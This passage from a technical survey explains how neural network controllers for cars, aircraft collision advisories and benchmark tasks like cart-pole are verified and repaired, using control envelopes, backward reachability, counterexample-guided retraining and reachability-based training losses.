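An engineer can also derive a safe set by hand and prove it correct. A control envelope is a rule for which actions are permitted in each state, together with a proof that the system stays safe as long as every action obeys the rule. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses such envelopes to verify neural controllers over an unlimited time horizon.

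Their running example is a car that approaches another car driving at constant speed. With distance and speed measured relative to the front car, this is the same problem as the wall. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits coasting for a period of length $T$ only if

$$2b\,(d-vT)>v^2,$$

that is, if the distance left after coasting exceeds the stopping distance. With the numbers for the wall, the left side is 350 and the right side is 400, so coasting is not allowed. A similar condition covers every other acceleration, with an extra clause for cars that reverse direction within the period. An interactive theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks that these rules prevent a collision over any number of periods, provided that the car starts with $d>0$ and $2bd\ge v^2$.

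The remaining step is to show that the network's outputs satisfy the envelope. Teuber and colleagues reduce this to checking, for the network alone, whether any state in the invariant set leads to an output that the envelope does not allow. If no state does, the proof for the envelope also applies to the closed loop.

The squared speed makes this question hard, because most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' tool, NCubeV, first encloses each curved constraint between line segments. It then divides the inputs into regions where an existing verifier can check linear constraints. When the verifier finds a counterexample, NCubeV computes the surrounding region in which every ReLU stays on the same linear piece. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can test the original curved constraint and discard the counterexample if the line segments caused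 it. The tool can list all the remaining counterexample regions, which an engineer can use for retraining.

For the car, Teuber and colleagues trained networks with two and four layers of 64 neurons. NCubeV took between 47 and 300 seconds per analysis, depending on the network and how fine the straight-line approximation was. It found that the larger network chose unsafe actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs. One such action, taken at a distance of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, led to a crash. At the test's maximum deceleration of 100, the car needed a distance of 3.1 to stop, but coasting for a single control period of 0.1 would have left it only 2.5.

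They also tried forward reachability tools on the larger network, using only 0.009 per cent of the state space. One tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control period. The other three reached no conclusion. NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove a retrained version safe for unlimited time, except in a small region very close to the front car. The difference is large, but the reachability tools date from 2022, and NCubeV had the advantage of an envelope that people had already worked out and proved.

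The largest test used a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision by climbing or descending. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is active. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. They excluded the advice that no action is necessary.

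| Previous advice | Result | Regions with unsafe advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Four stronger versions of these | unsafe | 5,259 to 11,323 | 3.66 to 4.89 h |

In one case, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The "do not climb" network passed only because the exact solver removed the false alarms that the straight-line approximation had caused. Both safe results depend on the other aircraft flying level. A less thorough search found that the same two networks could fail when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

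An envelope can be stricter than a repair needs. The check covers the whole invariant set, including states that the closed loop may never visit from its initial set. An envelope may also exclude safe actions, so *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) recommends making envelopes as general as the proof allows. With a narrow envelope, the repair would change good behaviour unnecessarily.

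NCubeV is also hard to scale, because its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and doubly exponentially with the number of network inputs. The collision-avoidance networks, with 270 ReLUs each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Finding the envelope is also difficult when no simple formula like the stopping distance exists. Hellwig and colleagues compute envelopes automatically as zonotopes and then check them in KeYmaera X, but their two examples have only two state variables each. They confirmed the last step, that one zonotope contains another, by looking at a plot, although they also give a method for proving it.

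### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Backward reachability finds the states that lead to the unsafe set. Which states these are depends on how the action is chosen, and different authors use the same name for different sets. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) defines the backreachable set as the states from which some available action leads to the unsafe set, and the backprojection set as those from which the controller's own action does. A losing set is smaller than either, because it contains only states from which every action leads to failure.

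A repair has to act in states that lead to failure under the current controller but lie outside the losing set. For the controller that coasts once and then brakes, the backprojection sets traced back from the wall include both the start at 45 metres and the state at 35 metres. Only the state at 35 metres is losing, so a change of action can save the car at 45 metres but not at 35.

In FaBRIC, a verification strategy that combines forward and backward analysis, Akinwande and colleagues compute backward sets for a fixed neural controller. Their plant model includes disturbances, so one state can have several possible successors. They therefore distinguish states that *may* reach a target from states that *must* reach it whatever the disturbance. Whether the computed set should be too large or too small depends on its use:

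| Computed set | Sound conclusion |
|---|---|
| Over-approximation of the states that may reach the unsafe set | If it does not meet the initial set, the controller is safe for the steps covered |
| Under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal | If it contains the initial set, the controller reaches the goal |
| Over-approximation of the losing set | From every state outside it, some sequence of actions is safe |
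| Under-approximation of the losing set | If it meets the initial set, no repair can make the whole initial set safe |

FaBRIC over-approximates the set of states from which the system may crash and under-approximates the set from which it must reach the goal. Reversing these directions would be unsound, because an under-approximation of the first set could omit a dangerous starting state, and an over-approximation of the second could include a state that misses the goal.

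Akinwande and colleagues over-approximate a backward set by looking for the smallest and largest value of each state variable that could lead to the target in one or more steps. They use the box these values define as the new search area, which tightens the bounds on the network and plant, and then repeat the process. On an aircraft model with six state variables, the final box had less than 1/2,900 the volume of the set an earlier method produced. For an under-approximation, they shrink the box or sample points in it to find a candidate set, then use forward reachability to prove that every state in that set reaches the target.

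FaBRIC runs forward analysis from the initial set for most of the horizon and backward analysis for the rest. Proving that the system avoids the unsafe set requires showing that no forward set meets it and that the last forward set meets none of the backward sets. On a steered vehicle with a horizon of 50 steps, replacing the last three forward steps with backward ones made this proof four to seven times faster. On the six-variable aircraft model, the proof was about 1.7 times faster, but proving that the aircraft reached its goal took longer than with forward analysis alone.

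The tests computed these backward sets for at most five steps, and in the car example, five steps back from the wall would not reach the first action. As in forward analysis, covering more steps either lengthens the calculation or loosens the bounds. The under-approximations become especially hard to compute in higher dimensions. On the aircraft model, an earlier sampling method found no usable set with up to 50 million samples, and Akinwande and colleagues' methods took between one and a half and just over five hours. The sets also apply to only one controller, so the engineer has to recompute them after a repair. They show which states are in danger under the current controller, but not whether a different action would help.

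### Learning the losing set from failures

A repair procedure can also start with only the unsafe set as its losing set and enlarge it as it finds failures, as Kresse and colleagues' procedure does. It adds a region only after establishing that no available action sequence can keep the system safe from there. The known losing set therefore under-approximates the true one, and forbidding actions that lead into it never rules out a workable repair. But an action that avoids the known losing set may still lead to a losing state that the procedure has not found. A one-step check therefore does not prove safety, and the procedure still has to verify the controller over many steps.

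This avoids computing a set for the whole state space, since only the states near actual failures matter. However, the search for safe continuations can take a lot of computation. If the car could choose among five braking strengths, there would be 78,125 action sequences over seven periods. With more state variables, the reachable set may also split into many boxes at each step, and the search must find a safe continuation for every box.

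## How can the verifier's counterexamples be used for retraining?

A repair procedure can use reinforcement learning to find better actions by trial and error, instead of searching exhaustively for safe ones. It retrains the policy in the states that the failed check identified. König and colleagues used this idea in a repair loop called VESPA (Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation). VESPA repairs decision trees, not neural networks, but some of its steps would work for both.

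The trees have up to seven levels of threshold tests on the state variables, and each path ends at a leaf with a fixed action. König and colleagues trained the trees with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm also used to train many neural controllers. PPO adjusts a policy in small steps, making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected.

### One round of VESPA

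The threshold tests divide the state space into boxes, one for each leaf. At every control step, the verifier cuts the current reachable set along the borders of these boxes, so that the controller takes a single action throughout each piece, and passes each piece through the plant model. The pieces can be boxes or zonotopes. Boxes can be cut exactly but lose some precision in the plant model, while zonotopes lose precision in the cuts but follow a linear plant exactly. The verifier discards any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action. For each remaining piece, it stores the list of actions that led to it.

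The computation stops at the first step where a piece leaves the safe set. VESPA takes the part of the piece outside the safe set and works backwards through the stored actions. If the last action pushed the cart left, VESPA computes the states from which a left push leads to the violation, then does the same for the action before that. The result after a fixed number of steps, called the lookback, is a counterexample region.

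The next round of training draws its start states from a mixture:

$$D=(1-p)\,D_0+p\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Unif}(C_i).$$

Here $D_0$ is the normal distribution of start states, $C_1,\dots,C_m$ are the counterexample regions, and $\mathrm{Unif}(C_i)$ is the uniform distribution over $C_i$. König and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, so half the episodes start in counterexample regions. With 100 regions, 0.5 per cent of episodes would start in each, whatever its size, so the policy practises even in tiny regions. The other half of the episodes start from states drawn from $D_0$, which helps keep the policy from forgetting what it could already do.

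A round of fine-tuning lasts 100,000 control steps. Each episode covers only what remains of the horizon, so episodes for a region that belongs to step 54 of 200 last 146 steps. VESPA then verifies the new policy. In the cart-pole experiment, it keeps the new policy if the proof covers at least as many steps as before. Otherwise it goes back to the old policy and fine-tunes it again with a different random seed.

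### How far back to start

The lookback determines whether the policy can still avoid the failure. The car that coasts for one step and then brakes fully hits the wall during the seventh control period. With a lookback of six steps, its practice episodes would start 35 metres from the wall, where it can no longer stop, so training could only delay the crash or make it less severe. With a lookback of seven, they would start at 45 metres, where the car can avoid the crash by braking immediately.

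Starting too early may also be a problem. PPO randomly varies the policy's actions, and over a long episode these variations could take the system away from the situation the policy was meant to train on.

VESPA does not check whether a counterexample region lies in the losing set, whereas Kresse and colleagues' procedure goes back one step at a time until it finds a safe continuation. König and colleagues set the lookback to 10 steps (0.2 seconds) after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps on a separate group of cart-pole policies.

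A task with a goal needs a longer lookback because the verifier can detect a missed goal only at the end of the horizon, and the mistake could have happened at any earlier step. For such a task, König and colleagues set the lookback to the full 200 steps, so all the counterexample regions lie in the initial set.

### Cart-pole: longer proofs, but none for the full horizon

The cart-pole starts almost centred, upright and at rest. For 200 steps, the policy must keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. König and colleagues fine-tuned each of 24 policies in two runs of up to 11 rounds. The policies came from 12 trained trees, each in its original form and in a pruned form that chooses the same actions with fewer tests. They included only trees for which the verifier found a violation before it ran out of memory, which excluded 13 others.

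To measure what the counterexamples contributed, the experiment included a comparison loop with the same fine-tuning, verification and rules for accepting a policy, but with only normal start states. Both loops gave a penalty of 100 when an episode reached an unsafe state.

| | Before repair | With counterexamples | Control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
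| Cart-pole: policies verified for 200 steps | none | none | none |
| Cart-pole: mean reward, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: initial set proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain car: runs fully proved | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: mean reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The counterexamples made the biggest difference early. VESPA reached a mean of at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, while the control loop needed ten rounds to get there. After three rounds, VESPA's policy had the longer proof in 26 of the 48 paired runs and the shorter one in five. The other 17 pairs were either equal or could not be ranked because the verifier ran out of memory before finding a violation.

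By the end, 40 of VESPA's 48 runs and 26 of the control runs had stopped at this memory limit. Their true results could be better than the table shows, and VESPA's advantage could be larger, since more of its runs were affected. Still, the control loop achieved about three quarters of VESPA's measured gain without using any counterexample regions. Much of the improvement therefore came from further training with a penalty for failure, and from keeping only policies that verified at least as well as the previous one.

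The cart-pole earns one point for every step until it fails, up to 500, so the fall in mean reward to 423 means that some of the fine-tuned policies failed before step 500 much more often than the originals had. VESPA extended the proofs within the first 200 steps but made failures more common over the full 500. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because their fine-tuning episodes ended at step 200. The median reward was still 492, so the damage was concentrated in a minority of runs. Conversely, one of König and colleagues' other policies had a near-maximal reward but passed verification for only 27 steps.

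One of König and colleagues' own tests shows that some of the counterexamples were false alarms, although they conclude that false alarms either did not occur or did not impair the fine-tuning. For 18 cart-pole policies, they took the part of the initial set that led to the first violation, split it into 16 boxes and verified each box separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the boxes passed the step at which the original check had failed. Since the verifier is sound, no real trajectory from that part of the initial set could have violated the requirement at that step.

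Retraining can tolerate the verifier's false alarms better than a repair that optimises the computed sets directly. The reward comes from simulation, so an episode that starts in a region wrongly suspected of being unsafe continues without a penalty. The false alarm wastes some training time but does not by itself push the policy away from a safe action. It can still affect which policies the loop keeps, because that decision depends on the verifier.

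### Mountain car: mostly complete proofs

In the mountain-car task, a car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. König and colleagues call a policy safe here if the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position, so safety means reaching a goal, with no unsafe set to avoid. They divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 pieces and verified each one with zonotopes, because the car's position and velocity strongly affect each other.

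None of the original policies passed. Within five rounds, VESPA produced a policy with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs. In the other seven, an average of roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the starting range remained unproved. The number of complete proofs rose from 49 to 53 in the last round, so further rounds might have repaired some of the remaining policies.

Many of the unproved pieces probably contained real failures. König and colleagues divided the starting range more coarsely and simulated 1,024 episodes from each piece that remained unproved under the original policies. In 98.6 per cent of these pieces, at least one episode missed the goal. They do not report the same test for the seven policies that remained unproved after fine-tuning.

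The control loop produced complete proofs in 46 runs, so the counterexamples helped less than the 53 successes might suggest. Only VESPA succeeded in 11 pairs, and only the control loop succeeded in four. If the counterexamples made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about one time in eight. The evidence is weaker still because the 60 runs started from only six policies. The small difference is not surprising, because over 40 per cent of the starting range was unproved at first, so normal training episodes often started in the unproved part anyway.

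### Retraining on simulated failures alone

Other methods retrain a controller without a verifier, using only what happens in simulation. STLGym, which Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes, leaves the start states alone and changes the reward. An engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the angle always stays below 12 degrees". STLGym then replaces the original reward with the robustness degree, which measures how far the system is from violating the requirement. For the cart-pole, the reward at step $t$ is

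$$r_t=\min_{t'\le t}\;\min\bigl(0.209-|\theta_{t'}|,\;2.4-|x_{t'}|\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle in radians and $x$ is the cart's position. The reward is the smallest safety margin so far in the episode, and it becomes negative if the cart-pole fails. The original reward gives one point per step whether the pole is perfectly upright or about to fall, so STLGym's reward contains more information about near misses.

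The way an engineer combines the requirements affects how well the policies learn. In one version, Hamilton added the angle and position margins instead of taking the smaller one. The position margin could contribute up to 2.4 points and the angle margin only 0.209, and the policies often neglected the angle. Weighting the two equally helped, but the policies still learned faster with the smaller margin alone.

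STLGym can also compute the robustness degree just once, at the end of an episode. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, policies trained with this single reward did not learn to do it reliably, while policies rewarded at every step did. Hamilton found the single value more useful for evaluation, because its sign shows whether the whole episode met the requirement.

Hamilton retrained cart-pole policies that had learned to balance for 200 steps, although some of the policies failed soon after that. The new requirement was that the cart should eventually stay within 0.5 units of the centre and the pole within five degrees of vertical. The retrained policies stayed stable in the example episodes, which ran for 500 steps. This suggests that a better reward can correct a fairly common failure without a verifier, but a few example episodes cannot rule out rare failures. In a cruise-control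 test by Kresse and colleagues, no controller fine-tuned with STLGym was safe in every simulation.

Another approach is to monitor the system as it runs and retrain on the states where something goes wrong. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, repair neural controllers in this way when nobody knows the equations of the plant. They train the controller together with a second network, $B$, which is meant to be a barrier function. A barrier function proves safety if it satisfies three conditions:

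- $B(x)\ge 0$ in every initial state.
- $B(x)<0$ in every unsafe state.
- Wherever $B(x)\ge 0$, its rate of change along the trajectory is at least $-B(x)$.

The last condition allows $B$ to fall towards zero but not below it. A system that starts with $B\ge 0$ can therefore never enter an unsafe state.

Yu and colleagues' simpler monitor flags any observed state that is unsafe or violates one of these conditions. If the barrier function is good enough, its conditions fail before the system becomes unsafe, so checking them can give an earlier warning than checking only for collisions. Another monitor estimates how soon a violation could happen and can flag states before it does. The procedure then retrains the controller and barrier function on the flagged states.

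They tested this on a delivery drone with eight state variables that had to avoid 1,024 other drones:

| Training data added | Flagged states | Time spent outside the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 93.99% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% |
| Unsafe states and barrier violations | 548 | 99.13% |
| Predicted violations, with the fewest states flagged | 146 | 99.06% |

The predictive monitor achieved a much better result with 146 states than the simplest method did with 878 unsafe states. This fits König and colleagues' reason for tracing violations back in time, which is that states where the failure has already happened are poor for training. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the better methods also used information from the barrier function.

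None of these results proves that a controller is safe. The repaired drone still spent nearly 1 per cent of its time in the unsafe set, and even the best barrier function violated its last condition more than 8 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee the repaired policy is safe, and they recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

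A verifier's regions are most useful when failures are too rare to show up in simulation. A fine-tuning round of 100,000 steps contains about 500 full-length episodes. For the cart-pole policy that failed from only 12 of $10^8$ start states, the chance that any of these episodes would begin in a failing start state is roughly 1 in 17,000. PPO's random actions would cause some other failures, but not necessarily the ones that matter for the final policy. If the verifier could trace a region around the rare failures, about half of the episodes would start in that region.

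The verifier also provides a stopping rule. Yu and colleagues' loop ends when the monitor finds no more violations in the trajectories it observes, whereas VESPA can end with a proof that covers the whole initial set. But VESPA needs an accurate plant model and enough memory to compute the reachable sets. Yu and colleagues only need to run the system, so they could work with a larger problem.

### From decision trees to neural networks

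Start states can be mixed in the same way for a neural network, and PPO can fine-tune it as usual. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024), Marzari, Liu and colleagues use a similar mixture for neural policies. Their method collects areas where the policy violated a behavioral preference and starts some episodes there, but reduces the share of these episodes over time. The policies performed better and needed less training data across walking, navigation and power network control tasks. Marzari and colleagues use formal verification to measure how often the policies violate the preference, not to prove that the closed loop is safe. Yang and colleagues (2022) also started training episodes from unsafe states when they repaired a rocket-lander controller.

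Tracing a violation back is harder with a neural network. A tree has one action for each piece of the reachable set, so VESPA can reverse the plant model with that action. A neural network can output a different action for every state in a piece, and the verifier has no single action to reverse. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* handles this in three stages for each step back:

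1. Ignore the network and find a box around all states from which any permitted action could lead to the target. This takes two linear optimisation problems per state variable.
2. Bound the network's output over this box with linear functions of the state.
3. Solve two more optimisation problems per variable to find a smaller box that is consistent with those bounds.

The cart-pole has four state variables, so this would require solving 16 optimisation problems for each target box and step. The resulting boxes can include states from which the network does not cause a failure, and this error can grow with each step. A lookback of ten steps could therefore include many harmless states in the retraining.

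The mountain-car experiment suggests a simpler method. If the lookback covers the whole horizon, the repair procedure only needs the pieces of the initial set that failed, and many verifiers for neural networks already divide the initial set into pieces. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, extend the horizon one step at a time and train neural controllers on the pieces that fail at the current step. This does not involve reversing the network, but if the mistake happens late in a long horizon, much of each episode may pass before the controller reaches it.

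Wu and colleagues also address the risk that new training undoes earlier progress. They keep a list of pieces whose reachable sets came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps, and continue to train on them as the horizon grows. VESPA has no such list and relies on normal start states and the next verification to catch new failures. A list could be especially useful for neural networks, because fine-tuning in one region can change their output in all the others.

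The counterexamples also have to come from a check of the whole closed loop. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computed the range of actions that neural policies could take at individual states if the sensor readings were slightly wrong. One policy's actions stayed within the safety margins at 98.4 per cent of the states tested, but the robot collided in 15 per cent of runs. Another policy stayed within the margins at only 97.4 per cent of states, yet the robot collided in 4 per cent of runs. Retraining on the states that fail this single-state check could raise the percentage that pass without removing the mistakes that lead to collisions several steps later.

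Verification is the hardest step to carry over to neural networks. Even for small trees and four state variables, it ran out of memory before step 200. A neural network avoids the fragmentation caused by a tree's many borders, but the verifier has to bound a continuously varying output at every step. Wu and colleagues note that these bounds loosen as the horizon grows. A larger share of the reported counterexamples may then be false alarms, and the fine-tuned policy may fail the next check even if it has learned to avoid the real failures.

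## How can a reachable set be turned into a training loss?

A reachability loss is computed from the reachable set itself, and training adjusts the controller's parameters until that set no longer overlaps the unsafe set. Retraining on counterexample regions uses the verifier only to choose where some episodes start, and the reward still comes from simulation.

### A task term and a safety term

The loss usually has two parts:

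$$L(\theta)=J(\theta)+\lambda\,h(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters. The task term $J$ is small when the controller performs the task well, and the safety term $h$ grows as the reachable set extends further into the unsafe set. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much safety counts. In a repair, $J$ can measure how far the new actions are from the original ones, so that training changes the controller no more than necessary.

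Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, used such a loss to retrain controllers that steer a rectangular robot through two rooms and a corridor. They first trained each network to imitate 500 collision-free trajectories from a path planner. Then they divided the free space into box-shaped cells and used interval bound propagation to compute, for each cell, a box $C'$ that contains every state the robot could reach from it in one step. The penalty for each box is

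$$V(C')=\mathrm{vol}(C')^{1/3}-\Bigl(\sum_{S}\mathrm{vol}(C'\cap S)\Bigr)^{1/3},$$

where the sum runs over the cells $S$ that contain only safe states. If $C'$ lies entirely within those cells, $V$ is zero. The cube root gives thin boxes more weight: a box with a volume of 0.001 that lies completely outside the safe cells has a penalty of 0.1. The safety term $h$ adds up the squares of these penalties.

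Looking one step ahead is enough here because the network sets the robot's velocity directly. The robot can therefore stop at once in any safe state, which makes the safe set controlled invariant. For a car that needs 40 metres to brake, the same loss would act too late unless the engineer first removed the losing set from the safe cells.

Vlantis and colleagues retrained three networks for 50 rounds each, raising $\lambda$ gradually from zero. The volume of the reachable boxes outside the safe cells fell by 85, 54 and 31 per cent. The number of cells with a possible violation fell by only 32, 15 and 10 per cent, and the task loss rose by 6 to 7 per cent. None of the networks passed the check completely. Some of the remaining overlap may be impossible to remove because some starting cells straddled an obstacle's boundary. These cells already contain unsafe states, and the robot may be unable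 to leave them in one short step. The remaining overlap is still useful because it shows where a collision is possible and puts an upper bound on how far the robot could intrude.

Wang and colleagues used a signed distance between the reachable set $R$ and the unsafe set $U$:

$$d_U=\begin{cases}-|R\cap U| & \text{if } R \text{ and } U \text{ overlap},\\[2pt] \inf_{x\in R,\,y\in U}\|x-y\|^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

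Here $|R\cap U|$ is the size of the overlap. A similar measure $d_G$ for the goal set is positive if the reachable set overlaps the goal and negative otherwise. Training maximises a weighted sum of the two measures until both are positive.

When the reachable set lies entirely inside the unsafe set, moving it slightly does not change the size of the overlap, so the gradient gives no direction for moving it out. Wang and colleagues' second measure, the Wasserstein distance, usually avoids this problem. It treats each set as a uniform layer of sand and measures the average distance the sand must move to turn one layer into the other. Training reduces the reachable set's distance to the goal and increases its distance to the unsafe set. However, the measure uses only the reachable set at the last step. If the system passes an obstacle halfway through, the verifier still checks for a collision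 there, but training on this distance does not directly push the earlier sets away from the obstacle.

Wang and colleagues treated the verifier as a black box and estimated gradients by changing the parameters slightly in both directions:

$$\nabla d_U\approx\frac{d_U(\theta+p)-d_U(\theta-p)}{2p}.$$

Wang and colleagues started from random parameters rather than a trained controller. They trained a linear controller with two parameters for a cruise-control system, and a network with two hidden neurons for an oscillator. Both passed verification after around 60 updates. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed more than 13,000 updates, and the verifier could not certify the controllers it produced. The update counts are not directly comparable, though, because each of Wang and colleagues' updates requires several reachability computations. On the oscillator, one update took 86 seconds,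 or 115 seconds with tighter reachable sets. The tighter sets reduced the number of updates from 55 to about 40, so the total time was almost the same.

### How loose bounds stall or enlarge a repair

A small example shows how much the loss depends on the way the verifier computes the set. The plant is $x'=x+u$, the controller is $u=-\theta x$, and the state starts in $[0,1]$. Safety requires $x'\le 0.6$. A trained controller with $\theta=0.3$ takes $x=1$ to 0.7, so it needs repair. Substituting the controller into the plant gives $x'=(1-\theta)x$, so any $\theta$ from 0.4 to 1 is safe.

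Plain interval arithmetic bounds $u$ within $[-\theta,0]$ and adds this interval to $[0,1]$. The resulting upper bound on the next state combines $x=1$ with $u=0$, although the controller outputs zero only at $x=0$. This bound is 1 for every $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and gives training no direction in which to change the controller.

If the verifier splits the initial set at 0.5, the lower piece has an upper bound of 0.5 and causes no alarm. In the upper piece, $u$ is at most $-0.5\theta$, which gives a bound of $1-0.5\theta$. Training can now lower this bound by increasing $\theta$, but $\theta$ has to reach 0.8 before the bound drops to 0.6.

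| How the verifier bounds $x'$ | Upper bound | Gradient in $\theta$ | Smallest $\theta$ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | $1$ | $0$ | none |
| Two pieces | $1-0.5\theta$ | $-0.5$ | 0.8 |
| Ten pieces | $1-0.9\theta$ | $-0.9$ | 0.44 |
| Keeping the dependence on $x$ | $1-\theta$ | $-1$ | 0.4 |

A loose bound can therefore stall a repair or make it larger than necessary. With two pieces, $\theta$ has to change by 0.5, which is five times the change actually needed.

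Wang and colleagues ran into the first problem when they tried to train a neural network for 75 steps of cruise control. The task requires the car to brake hard and then accelerate, so the controller has to react strongly to small changes in the state. This made the over-approximation of the reachable set so large that changing the parameters might not alter it at all, and training failed. They instead trained a neural network for the first six steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

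### Why a small loss may still leave a violation

Even with exact bounds, minimising a sum of two terms may not produce a safe controller. Suppose the task term in the example is $(\theta-0.3)^2$, which keeps the controller close to the original, and the safety term is the square of the amount by which the bound exceeds 0.6:

$$L(\theta)=(\theta-0.3)^2+\lambda\,\max(0,\,0.4-\theta)^2 .$$

The minimum is at

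$$\theta=\frac{0.3+0.4\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is below 0.4 for every finite $\lambda$. With $\lambda=9$, training stops at 0.39 and the largest next state is 0.61. As the violation shrinks, the square becomes so flat that even a slight pull towards the original controller outweighs it.

One simple remedy is to remove the square, so that the safety term keeps its slope right up to the limit. Any $\lambda$ of at least 0.2 then moves $\theta$ all the way to 0.4. Another is to train with a stricter limit than the final check uses. With a penalty on everything above 0.55, the squared version reaches 0.4 with $\lambda=2$. Both remedies still need a suitable weight, and with a real network the optimiser may get stuck before it reaches the minimum. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties may not produce a controller that meets the specification. The verifier therefore has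 to check the trained controller separately, whatever the final loss.

### Why the tightest bound may not train best

Experience with other neural networks suggests that the tightest bounds are not always the best for training, despite what the example implies. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) examined networks that had to withstand small changes in their inputs. Training with tighter relaxations gave worse certified results, and none of them consistently outperformed interval bound propagation, the loosest method. This happens because interval bounds change continuously with the network's parameters, while some tighter bounds jump or react very strongly to small parameter changes, which makes them hard to improve by gradient descent.

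*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss to remove these abrupt changes, so that training can benefit from tight bounds. It also notes that leading certified training methods deliberately make interval bounds too small, which makes the bounds unsound but restricts the network less. Reachability-based repair could do the same without weakening its certificate, because only the final check has to be sound. However, more repairs would finish training but fail this check.

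These results concern a single pass through a network, so they may not carry over to control loops, where interval errors can grow at every step and a loose bound is more likely to become useless.

For small ReLU networks, the loss can also be computed from exact reachable sets. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, argue that over-approximation limits which solutions training can find. Their loss is $1-r^*$, where $r^*$ is the smallest factor by which one can scale the input set so that its exact image still touches the unsafe set. If $r^*$ is greater than 1, the original input set is safe. In the example with $\theta=0.3$, the image only just touches the limit when the interval $[0,1]$ is shrunk around its centre to about 71 per cent of its width, so the loss is 0.29. At $\theta=0.4$, the loss is zero.

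Finding $r^*$ requires solving an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for the neurons, which takes exponentially long in the worst case. Chung and Kousik found the method practical for networks with up to 240 neurons. They used it to train a controller to keep a system with linear dynamics inside a given set, but their motivation was to correct networks that fail verification.

### Gradients through several steps

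Most violations take more than one step to develop, so the loss has to include a chain of sets. Let $s_k$ be the list of lower and upper limits of the box at step $k$, and let $s_{k+1}=G(s_k,\theta)$ be the verifier's calculation for the next step. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{ds_{k+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial G}{\partial s_k}\,\frac{ds_k}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the effect of the parameters on the latest action, and the second is their effect through all earlier actions. For the car that coasts for one step and hits the wall in the seventh control period, the second term is the important one, because only a different first action can prevent the crash.

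Errors in the bounds also pass along this chain. In the example with $u=-\theta x$, plain intervals give $[-\theta,1]$ after one step and $[-2\theta,\,1+\theta^2]$ after two. The one-step upper bound does not depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. The two-step upper bound rises as $\theta$ increases, although the true upper limit, $(1-\theta)^2$, falls. Training on the two-step bound would therefore reduce $\theta$ and make the controller less safe.

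The gradient can also become too large. If each step makes the box 1.5 times as wide, an error at the start is more than 3,000 times as large after 20 steps. The last few sets then dominate the loss, and a single update may change the controller too much. Memory is another limit, because the computer has to store the intermediate results of every step to calculate the gradient.

Training for an invariant set avoids the long chain. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) train a controller together with a set with flat faces, using a condition that guarantees the system never leaves the set, however long it runs. To verify this condition, they construct a larger system that contains the original one and only need to check the signs of the larger system's rates of change at a single point. Wu and colleagues chose a finite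 horizon instead because, they argue, invariant-set methods have been extremely hard to apply to any but the simplest systems.

### Lengthening the horizon step by step

Wu and colleagues' method extends the verified horizon one step at a time. It starts from a controller already trained by a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes the method closer to repair than most work on reachability losses. Its loss combines the usual reinforcement learning objective with a penalty on the failed and nearly failed initial regions.

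If the controller has to avoid an interval $[a,b]$ and the computed set is $[l,h]$, the penalty is

$$\max(h-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-l,\,0).$$

Suppose the obstacle occupies $[2,3]$ and the computed set is $[1.5,2.2]$. The penalty is $0.2\times1.5=0.3$. It falls to zero when the upper end drops to 2 or the lower end rises to 3, so the set can leave on either side. Here the gradient is steeper towards the nearer exit, on the left. Unlike the size of the overlap, the penalty changes when a set moves within the obstacle. For $[2.2,2.4]$ it is 0.32, and it decreases as the set moves left.

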